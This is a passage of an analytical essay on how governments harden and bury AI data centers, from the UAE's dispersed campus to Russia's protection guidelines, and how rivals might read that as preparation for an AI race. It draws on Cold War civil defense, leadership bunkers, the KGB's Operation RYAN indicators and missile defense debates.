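Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first Iranian attacks. The most detailed account is Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (September 11, 2026), which relies on six anonymous sources. The project under review is the UAE-US AI Campus, which has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, accounts for 1 gigawatt.

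The original plan put the whole project on a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. Four of Reuters' sources said the UAE would now probably spread it across the country as a network of data centers. Officials were considering building some of these underground and placing the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north and northeast. Three sources said the new design included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Construction of the first phase would continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

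Much of this may still change. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the project's details under "continuous review" to meet the standards expected of critical infrastructure.

Dispersing the campus suggests that it is meant for running finished models, which suits scattered sites better than training does. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and business in the country to the world's most advanced AI models, which is that kind of use. A rival might therefore worry less about a scattered network than about one enormous bunker. It could still worry somewhat, because an intelligence recursion would also involve running many copies of a finished model.

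Russia's Ministry of Digital Development approved recommendations for protecting data centers in October. An industry task force under the ministry sorted sites into three categories, according to The Insider. The highest, K1, covers strategic facilities whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. K2 covers sites that support economically or socially important systems in a region or industry, and K3 covers corporate data centers whose failure would mainly hurt the company. Under the recommendations, operators of existing sites should make them harder to see from the air and build layered defenses around them. Strategic sites still under construction should go underground or into bunkers, with protection that keeps the server halls, cooling and power working. The ministry also wants a coordination center to connect operators with emergency services, the police and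 the military.

These categories depend on what would stop working if a site failed. A K1 site might run a tax system or a payments network and have no advanced AI chips. Russia's planners were trying to keep the state functioning, a reason for protection that any government would recognize.

A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business told The Kyiv Independent that about 80% of Russia's data centers were in and around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. The governor of Kemerovo, a coal-mining region in Siberia, proposed putting data centers in exhausted open-pit mines and quarries. On November 12 Maksut Shadayev, the minister of digital development, said he would prefer companies to put data centers underground in Russia rather than move them abroad, according to Vedomosti's *Шадаев* (2026). His ministry planned to work out by the end of the year how to support building data centers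 in the regions, including with subsidized loans, according to Kommersant's *Минцифры предпочтет, чтобы дата-центры «уходили под землю», а не за границу* (2026).

The threat in the Gulf also remained. After the American midterm elections in November, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran would strike American economic targets, including AI data centers, if the war resumed. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* notes that Iran could not reach the United States itself with the methods it had used in the region.

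### What burying a data center costs

The published cost figures measure different things. The most detailed come from Larry Hall, owner of Survival Condo, a Kansas company that sells bunker real estate. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, reported his estimates two days after the first strikes on AWS. Hall estimated that a new underground, nuclear-hardened data center in the United States would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as a new building above ground. He expected it to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground.

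Russian estimates of the added cost are much lower in percentage terms. According to UA.News, an underground data center costs 30% to 40% more to build than a conventional one. The consultancy iKS-Consulting estimates that a data center costs an average of 1.2 to 1.3 billion rubles per megawatt of computing equipment, or about $15 million to $16 million at the late-October exchange rate. An underground site would then cost about $19 million to $23 million per megawatt.

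| Source | What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, quoting Hall | New underground shelter in the United States, without power, cooling or servers | Over $2,000 per square foot, twice the above-ground cost; over three years to build |
| Jones, quoting Hall | An existing bunker of 54,000 square feet, the cheapest his firm has priced | $45 million, or about $830 per square foot |
| UA.News | Construction of an underground data center in Russia | 30–40% more than a conventional one |
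| The Insider | What Russian operators charge their customers after adopting the ministry's measures | Up to 10% more |

Hall's doubling in cost and the Russian increase of 30% to 40% can both be right, because Hall leaves out power, cooling and servers, which cost money at any site. If the building made up a third of the construction bill, doubling its cost would raise the whole bill by about 33%. The 10% in the last row is a change in customers' prices, so it can't be compared directly with either figure.

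None of these estimates describes a buried frontier training cluster. Hall priced a shelter the size of an average data center at about $200 million, and most of his clients want something smaller. The Russian experts expect their country to build five to ten underground sites by 2031, of 5 to 10 megawatts each. Together they would have a capacity of 25 to 100 megawatts, at most a tenth of Stargate UAE's first phase. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a 1-gigawatt cluster has to get rid of a hundred times as much heat as a 10-megawatt site. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that frontier data centers were too large and hot to bury easily.

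Money seems a smaller obstacle than heat and time. Ten of Hall's average-sized shelters would cost $2 billion, about 7% of the budget for Stargate UAE. But his construction times imply that building underground could delay a site by more than a year and a half, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect protection to greatly reduce competitiveness. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would gain little from a bunker that took three years to build. It would do better to build ordinary buildings quickly and protect them with air defenses. Burial makes more sense for a government that expects a long race, or one that expects a war and isn't racing.

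Companies had mostly avoided the expense. John Bekisz, who works on data center security at the consultancy Guidepost, told Jones in March that protection against missiles had "not been the top priority." Operators worried more about car bombs and smuggled explosives, so they bought blast-proof windows, vehicle barriers, fences and cameras. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, said the cheapest way to protect data was to keep copies in different regions. The AWS customers who recovered in 2026 had done something similar.

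### How Iran and Ukraine have read the protection

The *Tehran Times*, an English-language Iranian newspaper, responded to the Emirati plans in an article headlined *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026). The newspaper described the redesign as proof that Iran's attacks had worked. It argued that the UAE had tied its economy to Washington's wars and was now paying for separate power supplies, cooling systems and guarded perimeters at every site. It expressed no concern that the UAE or the United States was protecting the campus to win an AI race.

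This is one newspaper's view, not a statement by the Iranian government, but it suggests an interpretation often missing from theories of the security dilemma. An attacker may see hardening as a sign that it is winning, because the victim now has to spend money on protection that it would have spent elsewhere. Such an attacker has no reason to feel threatened by a bunker, and may conclude that it should keep attacking, or threatening to attack, as Rezaei did in November.

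The article also made the plan sound more definite than it was. Reuters had reported that officials were considering mountain sites for their most sensitive data, and it had mentioned disused mines only as places where other countries had built data centers. The Tehran Times wrote that the UAE "will" bury its military and government data in disused mines and mountain vaults. The exaggeration probably did little harm here, since the newspaper wanted to advertise Iran's success. If a Chinese or American newspaper exaggerated a rival's plans for a training cluster in the same way, its readers might believe that the rival had already decided to fortify it.

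Ukrainian coverage was just as practical, and was more concerned with the war than with whether Yandex would build a superintelligence. The Kyiv Independent treated the Russian guidelines as the result of successful drone strikes, and said Moscow had to work out how to do comparable damage to Ukraine and how to protect its own data centers. It also said the strikes might slow Russia's AI development and affect its military technology. President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that the strikes had reduced bot activity on social media, a claim that others soon disputed.

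Neither case is a good test of the security dilemma. The fear that Hendrycks et al. describe arises only if a rival believes the owner of a data center could use it to gain a decisive advantage. Russia is years behind in AI, and the UAE depends on American chips and models. Ukraine and Iran had launched the drone attacks, so they also knew why Russia and the UAE wanted bunkers.

China's reaction would be more revealing. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. Beijing could therefore see a fortified campus in the Gulf as a protected branch of the American AI industry. But Iran had bombed data centers in the UAE a few months earlier, so Beijing could also see the fortifications as a defense against further attacks.

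The wars have made protection weaker evidence of aggression, because after 2026 more governments have an obvious peaceful reason for it. Rivals can infer little about a state's intentions from hardening if most peaceful states under threat would do it too. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat who covered the Gulf, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure there was "vitally necessary" and that every country in the region would look for ways to reduce the risk.

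This excuse works less well far from a war. A deep bunker in the middle of the United States or western China would be hard to explain as protection against the kind of drones that hit the Gulf. Both countries have a reason for lighter defenses, though. CSIS researchers warn, according to Thanh Niên, that terrorists inside the United States could attack data centers with armed commercial drones. Nets, jammers and interceptors would be a sensible response to that threat, but several hundred feet of rock would suggest that the owner was worried about another state's missiles. Even so, operators in the United States, China and Europe already have data centers in old mines, Cold War bunkers and caves.

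### American writing that ties protection to winning

A Chinese analyst wondering why Americans might protect their AI clusters would find some alarming answers in American policy writing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote it as evidence that many Americans believe a race is already underway. The comparison is loaded because the original Manhattan Project was a secret wartime program, carried out at guarded sites, that gave the United States the atomic bomb before anyone else.

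The commission's phrase is about racing and brings in protection only through the comparison. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) connects the two openly. It presents a choice between securing critical AI infrastructure now and ending up in "a late-stage race to superintelligence" with hardware and software that the Chinese Communist Party has compromised. It argues that security takes years to build and cannot be added at the end, so the country has to pay for it before the military importance of superintelligence is obvious to everyone. It calls for new data centers with security built in from the start.

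Some of this is plainly defensive, such as keeping an enemy's back doors out of chips. The same passage also warns that developers with a weak security culture might not be able to control what they build. But it presents protection as something the United States needs to be in good shape for the race. If an American cluster were hardened along these lines, readers in Beijing could point to a document that describes the hardening as preparation for a contest with China.

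Other American writers explain why it matters who wins the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay titled "The free world must prevail" in 2024. Rendall and colleagues cite him among those who argue that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and among those who worry that it could neutralize an enemy's nuclear deterrent. Wildeford and Delaney's proposal to harden American AI explicitly keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory. Someone who read all of these could reasonably conclude that Americans wanted to protect their clusters until they had an advantage that China's nuclear weapons could not offset.

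Statements by American political and business leaders encourage the same conclusion. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and everyone else. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." Neither was talking about bunkers, but their statements make it easier for someone already suspicious to see a bunker as preparation for a race.

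American companies have done far less than these texts envision. The commission can only make recommendations, and Aschenbrenner and the other writers speak for themselves. The commercial operators that Bekisz described in March were putting up fences and vehicle barriers. A foreign government that judged American intentions by construction alone would have found few signs of preparation for a siege, at least at private data centers. But governments often pay attention to words as well as buildings, and they tend to give more weight to whichever seems more threatening.

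### Whether Beijing believes in the race

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." They also expect policymakers in general to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because nobody has dealt with it before. This complacency could make governments careless about losing control of AI, but also less likely to start a preventive war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless.

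They do allow for an exception, in which either state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were to let its rival gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently improving themselves rapidly. A state that had paid little attention to a rival's cluster inside a mountain could then quickly come to find it intolerable, even if the facility had not changed.

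Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to move faster. They argue that spying on rival AI projects and preparing attacks on data centers are normal work for intelligence agencies and cyber commands, even when the stakes are low. Many American national security analysts already understand the argument about superintelligence, they write, and "we should assume" that their Chinese counterparts are just as alert. They quote no Chinese official or analyst in support. The assumption is sensible for a military planner, who has to prepare for a well-informed opponent, but it is poor evidence of what people in Beijing think.

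Both accounts may be partly right. Chinese intelligence officers could be following every American cluster while their leaders regard superintelligence as a fantasy. The analysts would then notice a new bunker, but their superiors would probably treat it like a protected power station or command post. The Iranian and Ukrainian reactions fit this pattern, since neither described protected data centers as preparation for a race. But those reactions don't show what Chinese officials say to one another, and a government that did see a rival's bunker as a step toward dominance might keep that assessment secret while it decided how to respond.

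Leaders may also change their minds about AI during a data center's lifetime. A site that the UAE or another American partner buries now to protect it from Iranian drones could still be in use many years from now. If Chinese leaders came to believe in superintelligence during that time, they would see a hardened site full of advanced American chips, and they could read American writing about the need to secure such sites and win the AI race. They might not give much weight to the drones that prompted the site's construction.

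## How did the United States and the Soviet Union read each other's civil defense?

Nobody knows how leaders in Washington or Beijing would react if a rival put its main training cluster inside a mountain. The Cold War offers a long record of two hostile governments watching each other's protective measures. Both the United States and the Soviet Union ran civil defense programs, which combined shelters, plans to evacuate cities, and stocks of food and medicine to limit deaths in a nuclear war. Officials in each capital studied the other's program, and archives have since released many of their secret papers, which are often calmer in tone than what people published at the time.

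### Why shelters could look offensive

Mutual assured destruction depends on exposed cities, so a government that sheltered its people seemed to be escaping it. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984), which supports shelters, describes this objection in order to reject it. According to the objection, only a government that expected to start a war would want to be less vulnerable, and in a crisis its rival would put its missiles on a hair trigger to fire before the civil defense preparations were complete.

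The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), an unclassified summary of American intelligence, estimated that American retaliation would cause well over 100 million Soviet casualties if Soviet leaders had only a few hours to prepare, but only the low tens of millions if they had a week or more to evacuate the cities. This difference worried people because it could let Soviet leaders take greater risks. Suppose they would accept any gamble with an expected toll of up to one million casualties. They could then run a 1% risk of a war that would cause 100 million casualties, but a 4% risk of one that would cause 25 million, so they could push harder over Berlin or the Middle East.

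Leaders do not really calculate this way, and they stood to lose factories as well as people. The same analysts thought that even a week of preparation would do little to protect Soviet factories from blast. A government that expected to be left with a ruined country might not be much bolder just because more of its citizens would survive.

Evacuation was the part of civil defense most likely to make a crisis worse, because it takes days and an enemy can see it. Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on President Carter's National Security Council staff, oversaw a study of the subject and passed its findings on to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense* (1978). (PRC stands for the Policy Review Committee, a group of senior officials.) According to the study, an American attack halfway through a Soviet evacuation would kill 30 million more people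 than an attack after the evacuation was complete. Evacuating Soviet cities as a precaution would therefore have given the United States several days in which attacking looked better than waiting.

### The public alarm of the 1970s

In the mid-1970s, several American writers argued that Moscow was preparing to survive and win a nuclear war. Leon Gouré, a Soviet specialist at the University of Miami, used Soviet manuals and other published material to make this case in *War Survival in Soviet Strategy* (1976). T. K. Jones, a Boeing executive, estimated that evacuation and simple earth-covered shelters would let nearly all Soviet citizens survive, and that Soviet industry could recover within a few years. A May 1977 study listed in The Black Vault's *Cold War Preparation and Survival* attributed the shelters to a Soviet desire for strategic superiority that would defeat the American strategy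 of assured destruction.

The best-known version came from Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who in 1976 had led a team of outside experts that challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet strategy. In *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight & Win a Nuclear War*, published in Commentary in 1977, he argued that Soviet strategists had never accepted the idea that nuclear weapons were useful only as a deterrent. He also argued that a country that had lost tens of millions of people to wars, famine and purges would judge "unacceptable" losses differently from the United States. In autumn 1977 he told a student audience that the Soviets would surpass the United States in almost every aspect of nuclear arms development by 1981 or 1982, according to Gadecki (1977), in *U.S. Defense*. He later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that Americans had treated their own doctrine as an axiom and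 presumed that the Russians thought the same way.

These writers were right that Soviet doctrine differed from American doctrine, but their inference that planning to survive a war made the Soviets readier to start one was weaker. They also relied on Soviet plans, which describe what planners hoped would happen. At a 1976 U.S. congressional hearing, one member complained that "asymmetry", the Pentagon's word for the difference in civil defense, sounded like a longer word for "gap". He recalled earlier gaps that had cost a lot of money to close and had then turned out to be imaginary or unimportant.

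### What American intelligence counted

The CIA agreed with the alarmed writers about Soviet aims. Its analysts wrote in 1978 that Moscow treated civil defense as part of its military strategy, and that Soviet leaders hoped civil defense and their other forces would leave the country in a stronger position than its enemies after a war. The program had more than 100,000 full-time staff under military command and, on paper, more than 16 million participants, though many took part only perfunctorily.

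The Soviet program's physical protection was much more modest than its organization. The Soviets had built at least 15,000 blast shelters, with room for 10 to 20 million people, or 10% to 20% of the population of the larger cities. The range comes from Soviet manuals, which allowed each person either one square meter or half of one. Key factories could shelter 12% to 24% of their workers. Moscow's subway could have held another 17% to 34% of the city's people, but the CIA left subways out of its total because it did not know whether they had life-support systems or whether the Soviets planned to use them for evacuation.

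The Soviet Union did very little to protect its industry. Its manuals recommended spreading factories out and reinforcing them, but managers kept putting new plants beside old ones, and fuel depots had filled their open spaces with more storage tanks. Soviet guidelines told managers to harden buildings only when they could afford it. A foreign analyst relying only on the manuals would have expected a dispersed and fortified economy, when actual construction was making it more vulnerable.

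Even the cost of the Soviet program depended on whether analysts counted it in rubles or dollars. The CIA estimated that three large parts of the program (full-time staff, military civil defense units and shelter construction) cost about 400 million rubles in 1976, less than 1% of its estimate of Soviet defense spending. Reproducing the same three parts in the United States would have cost about $2 billion, nine times what American federal, state and local governments were spending on civil defense. About 70% of the $2 billion was for manpower, priced at American wages, and the CIA cautioned that the dollar figure did not reflect the burden on the Soviet economy.

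The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders "cannot have confidence" in how well their civil defense would work, and did not believe it would embolden them to expose the country to a higher risk of nuclear attack. They noted that many Soviet citizens did not take the program seriously, some officials resented spending labor on it, and the CIA had no evidence that any large city had practiced an evacuation. An official American assessment in the National Security Archive similarly finds that the Soviets had planned seriously to fight and survive a nuclear war, but that their leaders understood how destructive it would be and wanted to avoid it.

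Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was less certain, calling Soviet civil defense "a large question mark" in its 1979 report *The Effects of Nuclear War*, reproduced by the Atomic Archive. It reported that skeptics accused the alarmed writers of treating speculation about a plan as evidence that it existed, and its existence as evidence that it would work. Estimates of Soviet deaths varied widely, and nobody could test them without a war. A 1977 summary for the Carter White House, held by the Internet Archive, put Soviet deaths below 10 million after seven days of evacuation, while Huntington's study gave 23 to 50 million for a massive exchange in 1978.

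CIA officials also worried about how Moscow would interpret the agency's *Unclassified Study of Soviet Civil Defense*. In a memorandum, they predicted that Soviet leaders would ask why Washington was publishing estimates of a nuclear attack's effects when the two countries seemed close to an arms control agreement.

### The argument inside Carter's government

Carter had ordered the study in part because the public argument had made Soviet shelters a political issue. According to Huntington's summary, the analysts disagreed about their importance. Some thought that Soviet protection could encourage Moscow to take risks and let it coerce the United States. Others thought it irrelevant, since no American leader in a past crisis had paid attention to shelters and the destruction would be enormous anyway. A third group thought civil defense dangerous because it could lead policymakers to believe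 wrongly that they could limit the damage. The summary adds that unrealistic claims for shelters might harm perceptions more than the shelters did. Gouré, Pipes and Jones were telling American readers that Soviet civil defense worked, though they were not defending it.

Huntington's figures for the mid-1980s show how easily a reader could overestimate how much shelters help. Each entry is the share of the population that would survive the immediate effects of a major nuclear exchange.

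| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side evacuates | 35–65% | 60–80% |
| Only the Soviet Union evacuates, as each side then planned | 35–65% | 80–90% |
| Both evacuate | 60–90% | 80–90% |
| Both evacuate, and the attacker targets the people who have left | 50–70% | 70–80% |

Huntington emphasized the second row to Brzezinski. At the midpoint of each range, 50% of Americans and 85% of Soviet citizens would survive, a gap of 35 points. Without evacuation, the gap is still 20 points. The study attributes the difference in survival rates mainly to the heavier attack it assumed on the United States, because the Soviet Union could deliver more explosive power. More than half of the supposed civil defense gap therefore came from the difference in explosive power.

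According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* (1978), Defense Secretary Harold Brown said at the August 3 meeting that he did not worry about Soviet civil defense being effective. Spurgeon Keeny of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought it wholly ineffective. Brzezinski was more concerned with a crisis in which the Soviets evacuated in good order while Americans fled in chaos, which would weaken the president's bargaining position. He wanted the United States to seek "equivalent survivability", meaning that roughly equal shares of each country would survive.

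Brzezinski also proposed bringing civil defense into the next round of arms talks. If the Soviets refused to cut their program, he said, that would be a sure sign they were serious about their doctrine of fighting a nuclear war. Brown rejected this. The proposed test has the same flaw as the claim by Hendrycks and Khoja that hardening an AI project under threat proves hostile intent. The CIA had traced Soviet interest in civil defense partly to the Second World War and a long tradition of homeland defense, so a Soviet government acting out of fear would probably have refused too.

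Carter signed Presidential Directive 41, the new civil defense policy, that September. According to a White House review of Carter's strategic policy, in the National Security Archive, the directive revived the idea that defense is part of the strategic balance, "even if only a small part". Most agencies supported a program that would have cost $193 million in its first year, compared with $140 million for the existing one. It centered on crisis relocation, the plan to move people out of likely target areas when war seemed close. Planners had begun to develop crisis relocation under President Ford, according to Chipman, a federal civil defense official. The government hoped better planning would cut the time needed to prepare an evacuation from a year to one or two weeks.

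Congress never paid for much of this. *Our Missing Shield*, an official history of the American program published soon after the directive, blames presidents and Congress for indifference and neglect, and finds that civil defense was never enough to give Americans substantial protection. In 1982 President Reagan asked for about $4.2 billion over seven years, mostly for relocation, and Congress refused most of that too.

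### How Moscow regarded American shelters

The American program had looked most threatening two decades earlier. In a July 1961 speech during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy asked Congress for more troops, larger draft calls and $207 million for fallout shelters. He described civil defense as insurance in case an enemy miscalculated, but a Soviet listener could have taken it as one more step toward war over Berlin, since he requested it alongside military measures.

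Soviet military writers do not seem to have found American civil defense frightening. A 1964 book edited by Marshal Andrei Grechko, later the Soviet defense minister, described it as helpless during the Cuban missile crisis, according to a collection of Soviet texts and CIA papers. Mocking a rival's shelters was also good propaganda. In November 1978 Radio Moscow told Chinese listeners that China's deep tunnels could never protect them from nuclear bombs, while the Soviet Union was building shelters for its own cities. Spending on the American program fell in any case, from $550 million in the main year of Kennedy's program to $115 million under Nixon in 1974, both in 1979 dollars.

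American officials considered how a bigger program would look to Moscow. According to briefing papers for a December 1976 meeting of Ford's National Security Council, in the Ford Library (1976), nobody could mistake the proposed program for an attempt to develop a first-strike capability, because it was moderate in cost and depended on a rapid buildup during a crisis. The point about cost is sensible, since a state planning a surprise attack would want shelters ready beforehand. The reliance on a rapid buildup is less reassuring, because the program would draw little attention in peacetime but would alarm Moscow during a crisis, when alarm would be most dangerous.

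When Brown asked at the 1978 meeting how American civil defense affected Soviet perceptions, CIA Director Stansfield Turner had no firm answer. One school of thought held that the Soviets cared only about American offensive weapons, and another that they cared about defenses as well. Turner expected an improved program to have only a mild effect.

The classified reasoning behind Directive 41 would have worried Moscow more than the budget did. Officials planned to describe the policy in public largely as insurance, but the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council*, an August 1978 draft, shows that they also wanted it to reduce the chance that the Soviets could coerce the United States. Huntington went further in his summary, arguing that unequal survival would make it hard for the United States to maximize its postwar power relative to the enemy. This goal was very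 close to the Soviet aim that Americans found sinister. Neither government was planning to start a war, but both wanted to come out ahead if one happened.

### What the KGB told its officers to watch

In 1981 the Soviet leadership ordered its intelligence services to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. They called the effort Operation RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Civil defense was on the list from early on. An instruction quoted in CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky, the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of* lists twenty indications of an attack, and tells officers to keep watch on bomb shelters and evacuation routes and to recruit agents inside civil defense organizations. (Gordievsky was a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain.)

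The fullest list of warning signs is the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which Moscow shared with East German intelligence. It has 292 indicators, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, and one of its five areas is civil defense. Officers were to watch the new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which Carter had created partly to run civil defense. The list includes the address of FEMA's headquarters. Other signs included mass blood drives, early release of hospital patients, the closing of large museums, and preparation of roads for evacuation.

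Nearly all of these are signs of a country getting ready within days or weeks. Workers clearing unnecessary items out of a shelter counted as evidence of an attack, but an empty shelter did not. One entry, on installing shelters and camouflaged quarters, could be taken to cover new construction, but the detailed signs beneath it concern existing rooms, such as checks of their ventilation and electricity. The KGB seems to have accepted standing protection as normal and worried about sudden changes in it.

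The economic section is closer to data center protection. It includes extra physical protection for the most important industrial sites and the move of company headquarters into shelters. It also names the underground site in New Jersey where AT&T, then the main American telephone company, would move its operations. A government with a list like this might ignore an AI developer that hardened its site over several years in peacetime, but it would probably notice if the developer suddenly moved its engineers and backup chips underground during a crisis over Taiwan.

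American officials looked for much the same thing in the Soviet Union. Turner expected satellites and other systems to detect a Soviet evacuation, and Keeny thought it would give Washington extra warning. Preparations short of evacuation were harder to judge. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that if the Soviets stocked shelters, hardened factories and gave civil defense training before attacking, Americans might think the Soviets were guarding against an attack.

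Many of the KGB's indicators were poor evidence of preparations for war, and a service that tracks enough weak indicators will usually find some. In February 1983 Moscow asked its London station to report any rise in blood purchases or prices. As E-International Relations' *Did Oleg Gordievsky's Espionage Hasten the End of the Cold War?* points out, British donors are unpaid and donation campaigns are routine. The list also told officers to note lit windows in government buildings, which could just mean that officials were working late.

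The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a study of the Soviet war scare of 1983, concludes that the fear behind RYAN was probably genuine and connects it to the memory of Germany's surprise invasion in 1941. According to the Wilson Center, some historians rank the alarm over Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, just behind the Cuban missile crisis, while others see much less danger. Nothing suggests that American shelters caused the fear. By then Pipes had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff and Jones held a Pentagon post, which gave Moscow better reasons than the shelters did to wonder whether Americans thought they could win a nuclear war.

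### Bunkers for leaders

Leadership bunkers are a closer parallel to a buried training cluster than public shelters are. They were secret, expensive and deep, and they protected the people who would decide whether to fight. In 1978 the CIA thought that Soviet hardened command posts could probably hold about 110,000 officials, from national leaders down to factory managers and civil defense staff. All the fixed shelters that American intelligence had found were vulnerable to a direct hit, but analysts assumed the top leaders had somewhere else to go.

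A bunker for leaders can strengthen deterrence, as a hardened missile does, because retaliation requires someone alive to order it. It can also make leaders readier to start a war that would kill everybody else. The United States had such sites too. In the 1978 meeting, one official described an arc of hardened sites around Washington that dated from the Eisenhower years and had improved little since. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, later complained that secrecy and poor analysis had delayed decisions about this program (Odom, in *A Review of Continuity for Government Programs*). The KGB list included the president's sudden departure to the shelter at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

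The most notorious Soviet site was Yamantau, a mountain in the southern Urals where construction of an enormous underground complex went on for decades, into the 1990s and after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Satellites could show the roads, rail lines and tunnel entrances, but not what was inside. Russian officials explained it at different times as a mine, a warehouse and a shelter. American officials suspected that it was for running the country during a nuclear war, but never publicly established its purpose. The changing explanations made the suspicion last longer than the digging alone would have.

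Soviet bunkers changed American weapons and war plans in a way that shelters for the public did not. The White House review found that retargeting could do little to reduce the number of lives that Soviet evacuation might save. But in 1980 Carter's Presidential Directive 59 put more emphasis on the ability to strike Soviet leaders and their command posts, and a top-secret American study, now on the Internet Archive (1983), examined how vulnerable the leaders' wartime sites were. The United States kept the B53, a nine-megaton bomb, in service largely to threaten deeply buried targets. In 1997 it replaced the B53 with the B61-11, which burrows into the ground before it explodes.

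According to Huntington's study, an attacker can overcome hardening in place by changing the type or number of weapons it aims at a site, but dispersal is harder to defeat. This is a reason for the owner of an AI data center to spread out chips and backups before burying them. If a government buried its only frontier training cluster too deep for conventional bombs, its rival might start planning to use nuclear ones.

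## Why did missile defense alarm rivals more than hardened missile silos did?

In 1978 Jervis distinguished hardening missiles, which can reassure a rival, from defending cities, which threatens one. This distinction had already shaped arms control by then. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nearly all missile defenses, but they never limited how much a state could harden its missile silos.

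### What 100 interceptors can do

Suppose states A and B each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, and A also has 100 interceptors, missiles that each destroy one incoming warhead in flight. If B launches its whole force, 900 warheads get through and A is destroyed anyway. But if A attacks first and destroys 900 of B's warheads, B has only 100 left, and the interceptors might stop them all.

| Warheads that reach A | A has no interceptors | A has 100 interceptors |
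|---|---|---|
| B launches its full force | 1,000 | 900 |
| A strikes first, and 100 of B's warheads survive | 100 | 0 |
| A strikes first, but B has hardened its silos and 400 survive | 400 | 300 |

State A's missile interceptors make a real difference only if A starts the war, so its rival, state B, has reason to doubt that they are purely defensive. B's hardened silos make a difference only if A attacks them, so A can tolerate them as long as it does not plan to attack them.

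B may build more warheads instead. To be sure that 100 would get past A's 100 interceptors after a first strike, B now needs 200 to survive. If only a tenth survive, B needs 2,000 warheads, up from 1,000 before A had interceptors. A may take the buildup as a sign of hostility.

Real interceptors often miss, but a cautious opponent cannot count on that. In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said security depends on assuming the worst plausible case. Senator Edmund Muskie made the same point about the Soviets in 1969, according to the Congressional Record. Americans were deploying a system they doubted would work, but Moscow would respond as if it worked perfectly, and a few months of Soviet missile production could cancel the benefit.

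### How Moscow came around

The Soviet Union at first favored missile defense. It intercepted a ballistic missile in 1961, before any other country, and in the 1960s began building a defense around Moscow that Americans called Galosh. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev remembers the leadership's "naively simple" position that defense was good and offense was evil. In *On Libya Antimissile defense*, Timerbaev (2023) credits a colleague at the foreign ministry with seeing the problem early. The colleague thought that nobody could build an effective defense of the whole country, and that trying would only provoke the other side into building more missiles.

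In January 1967 President Johnson urged Moscow to stop deploying missile defenses. At a London news conference the next month, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that defensive systems that deter attack "cannot be considered as the cause of arms races." Yet six days later, according to the New York Times report *Russians Agree to Missile Talks* (Anderson, 1967), the Communist Party newspaper Pravda described his remarks as an offer to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons. Johnson announced in early March that Kosygin had agreed to talks.

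Over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, McNamara tried to persuade Kosygin that missile defenses were destabilizing. The National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes the premier as "bemused". Most people would start with Kosygin's view, because it takes some arithmetic to see why a weapon that can only destroy other weapons might be a threat.

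McNamara made his argument public in San Francisco on September 18. He said that if the United States deployed a heavy missile defense system across the country, the Soviets would have a strong motive to expand their offensive forces enough to cancel the American advantage. He called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", according to the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*. In private, he expected such a race to last two decades, cost each side $30 billion to $40 billion, and leave neither better off.

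McNamara then announced that the United States would build a light missile defense anyway, aimed at China. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000), a collection of declassified documents, attributes the decision to pressure from hawks in Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By choosing a small system, McNamara avoided provoking Moscow and let the Joint Chiefs hope for a bigger one later.

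A rival cannot tell from the hardware alone which country a missile defense is meant to stop. In 1965, a panel of presidential science advisers warned that a system built against Chinese missiles could also work against Soviet ones, which would encourage Moscow to build more missiles and better decoys. Denis Healey, the British defense minister, raised a similar objection a few weeks after McNamara's speech, and McNamara replied that a defense directed at China would not start a new spiral in the arms race.

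### Moving the defense from cities to silos

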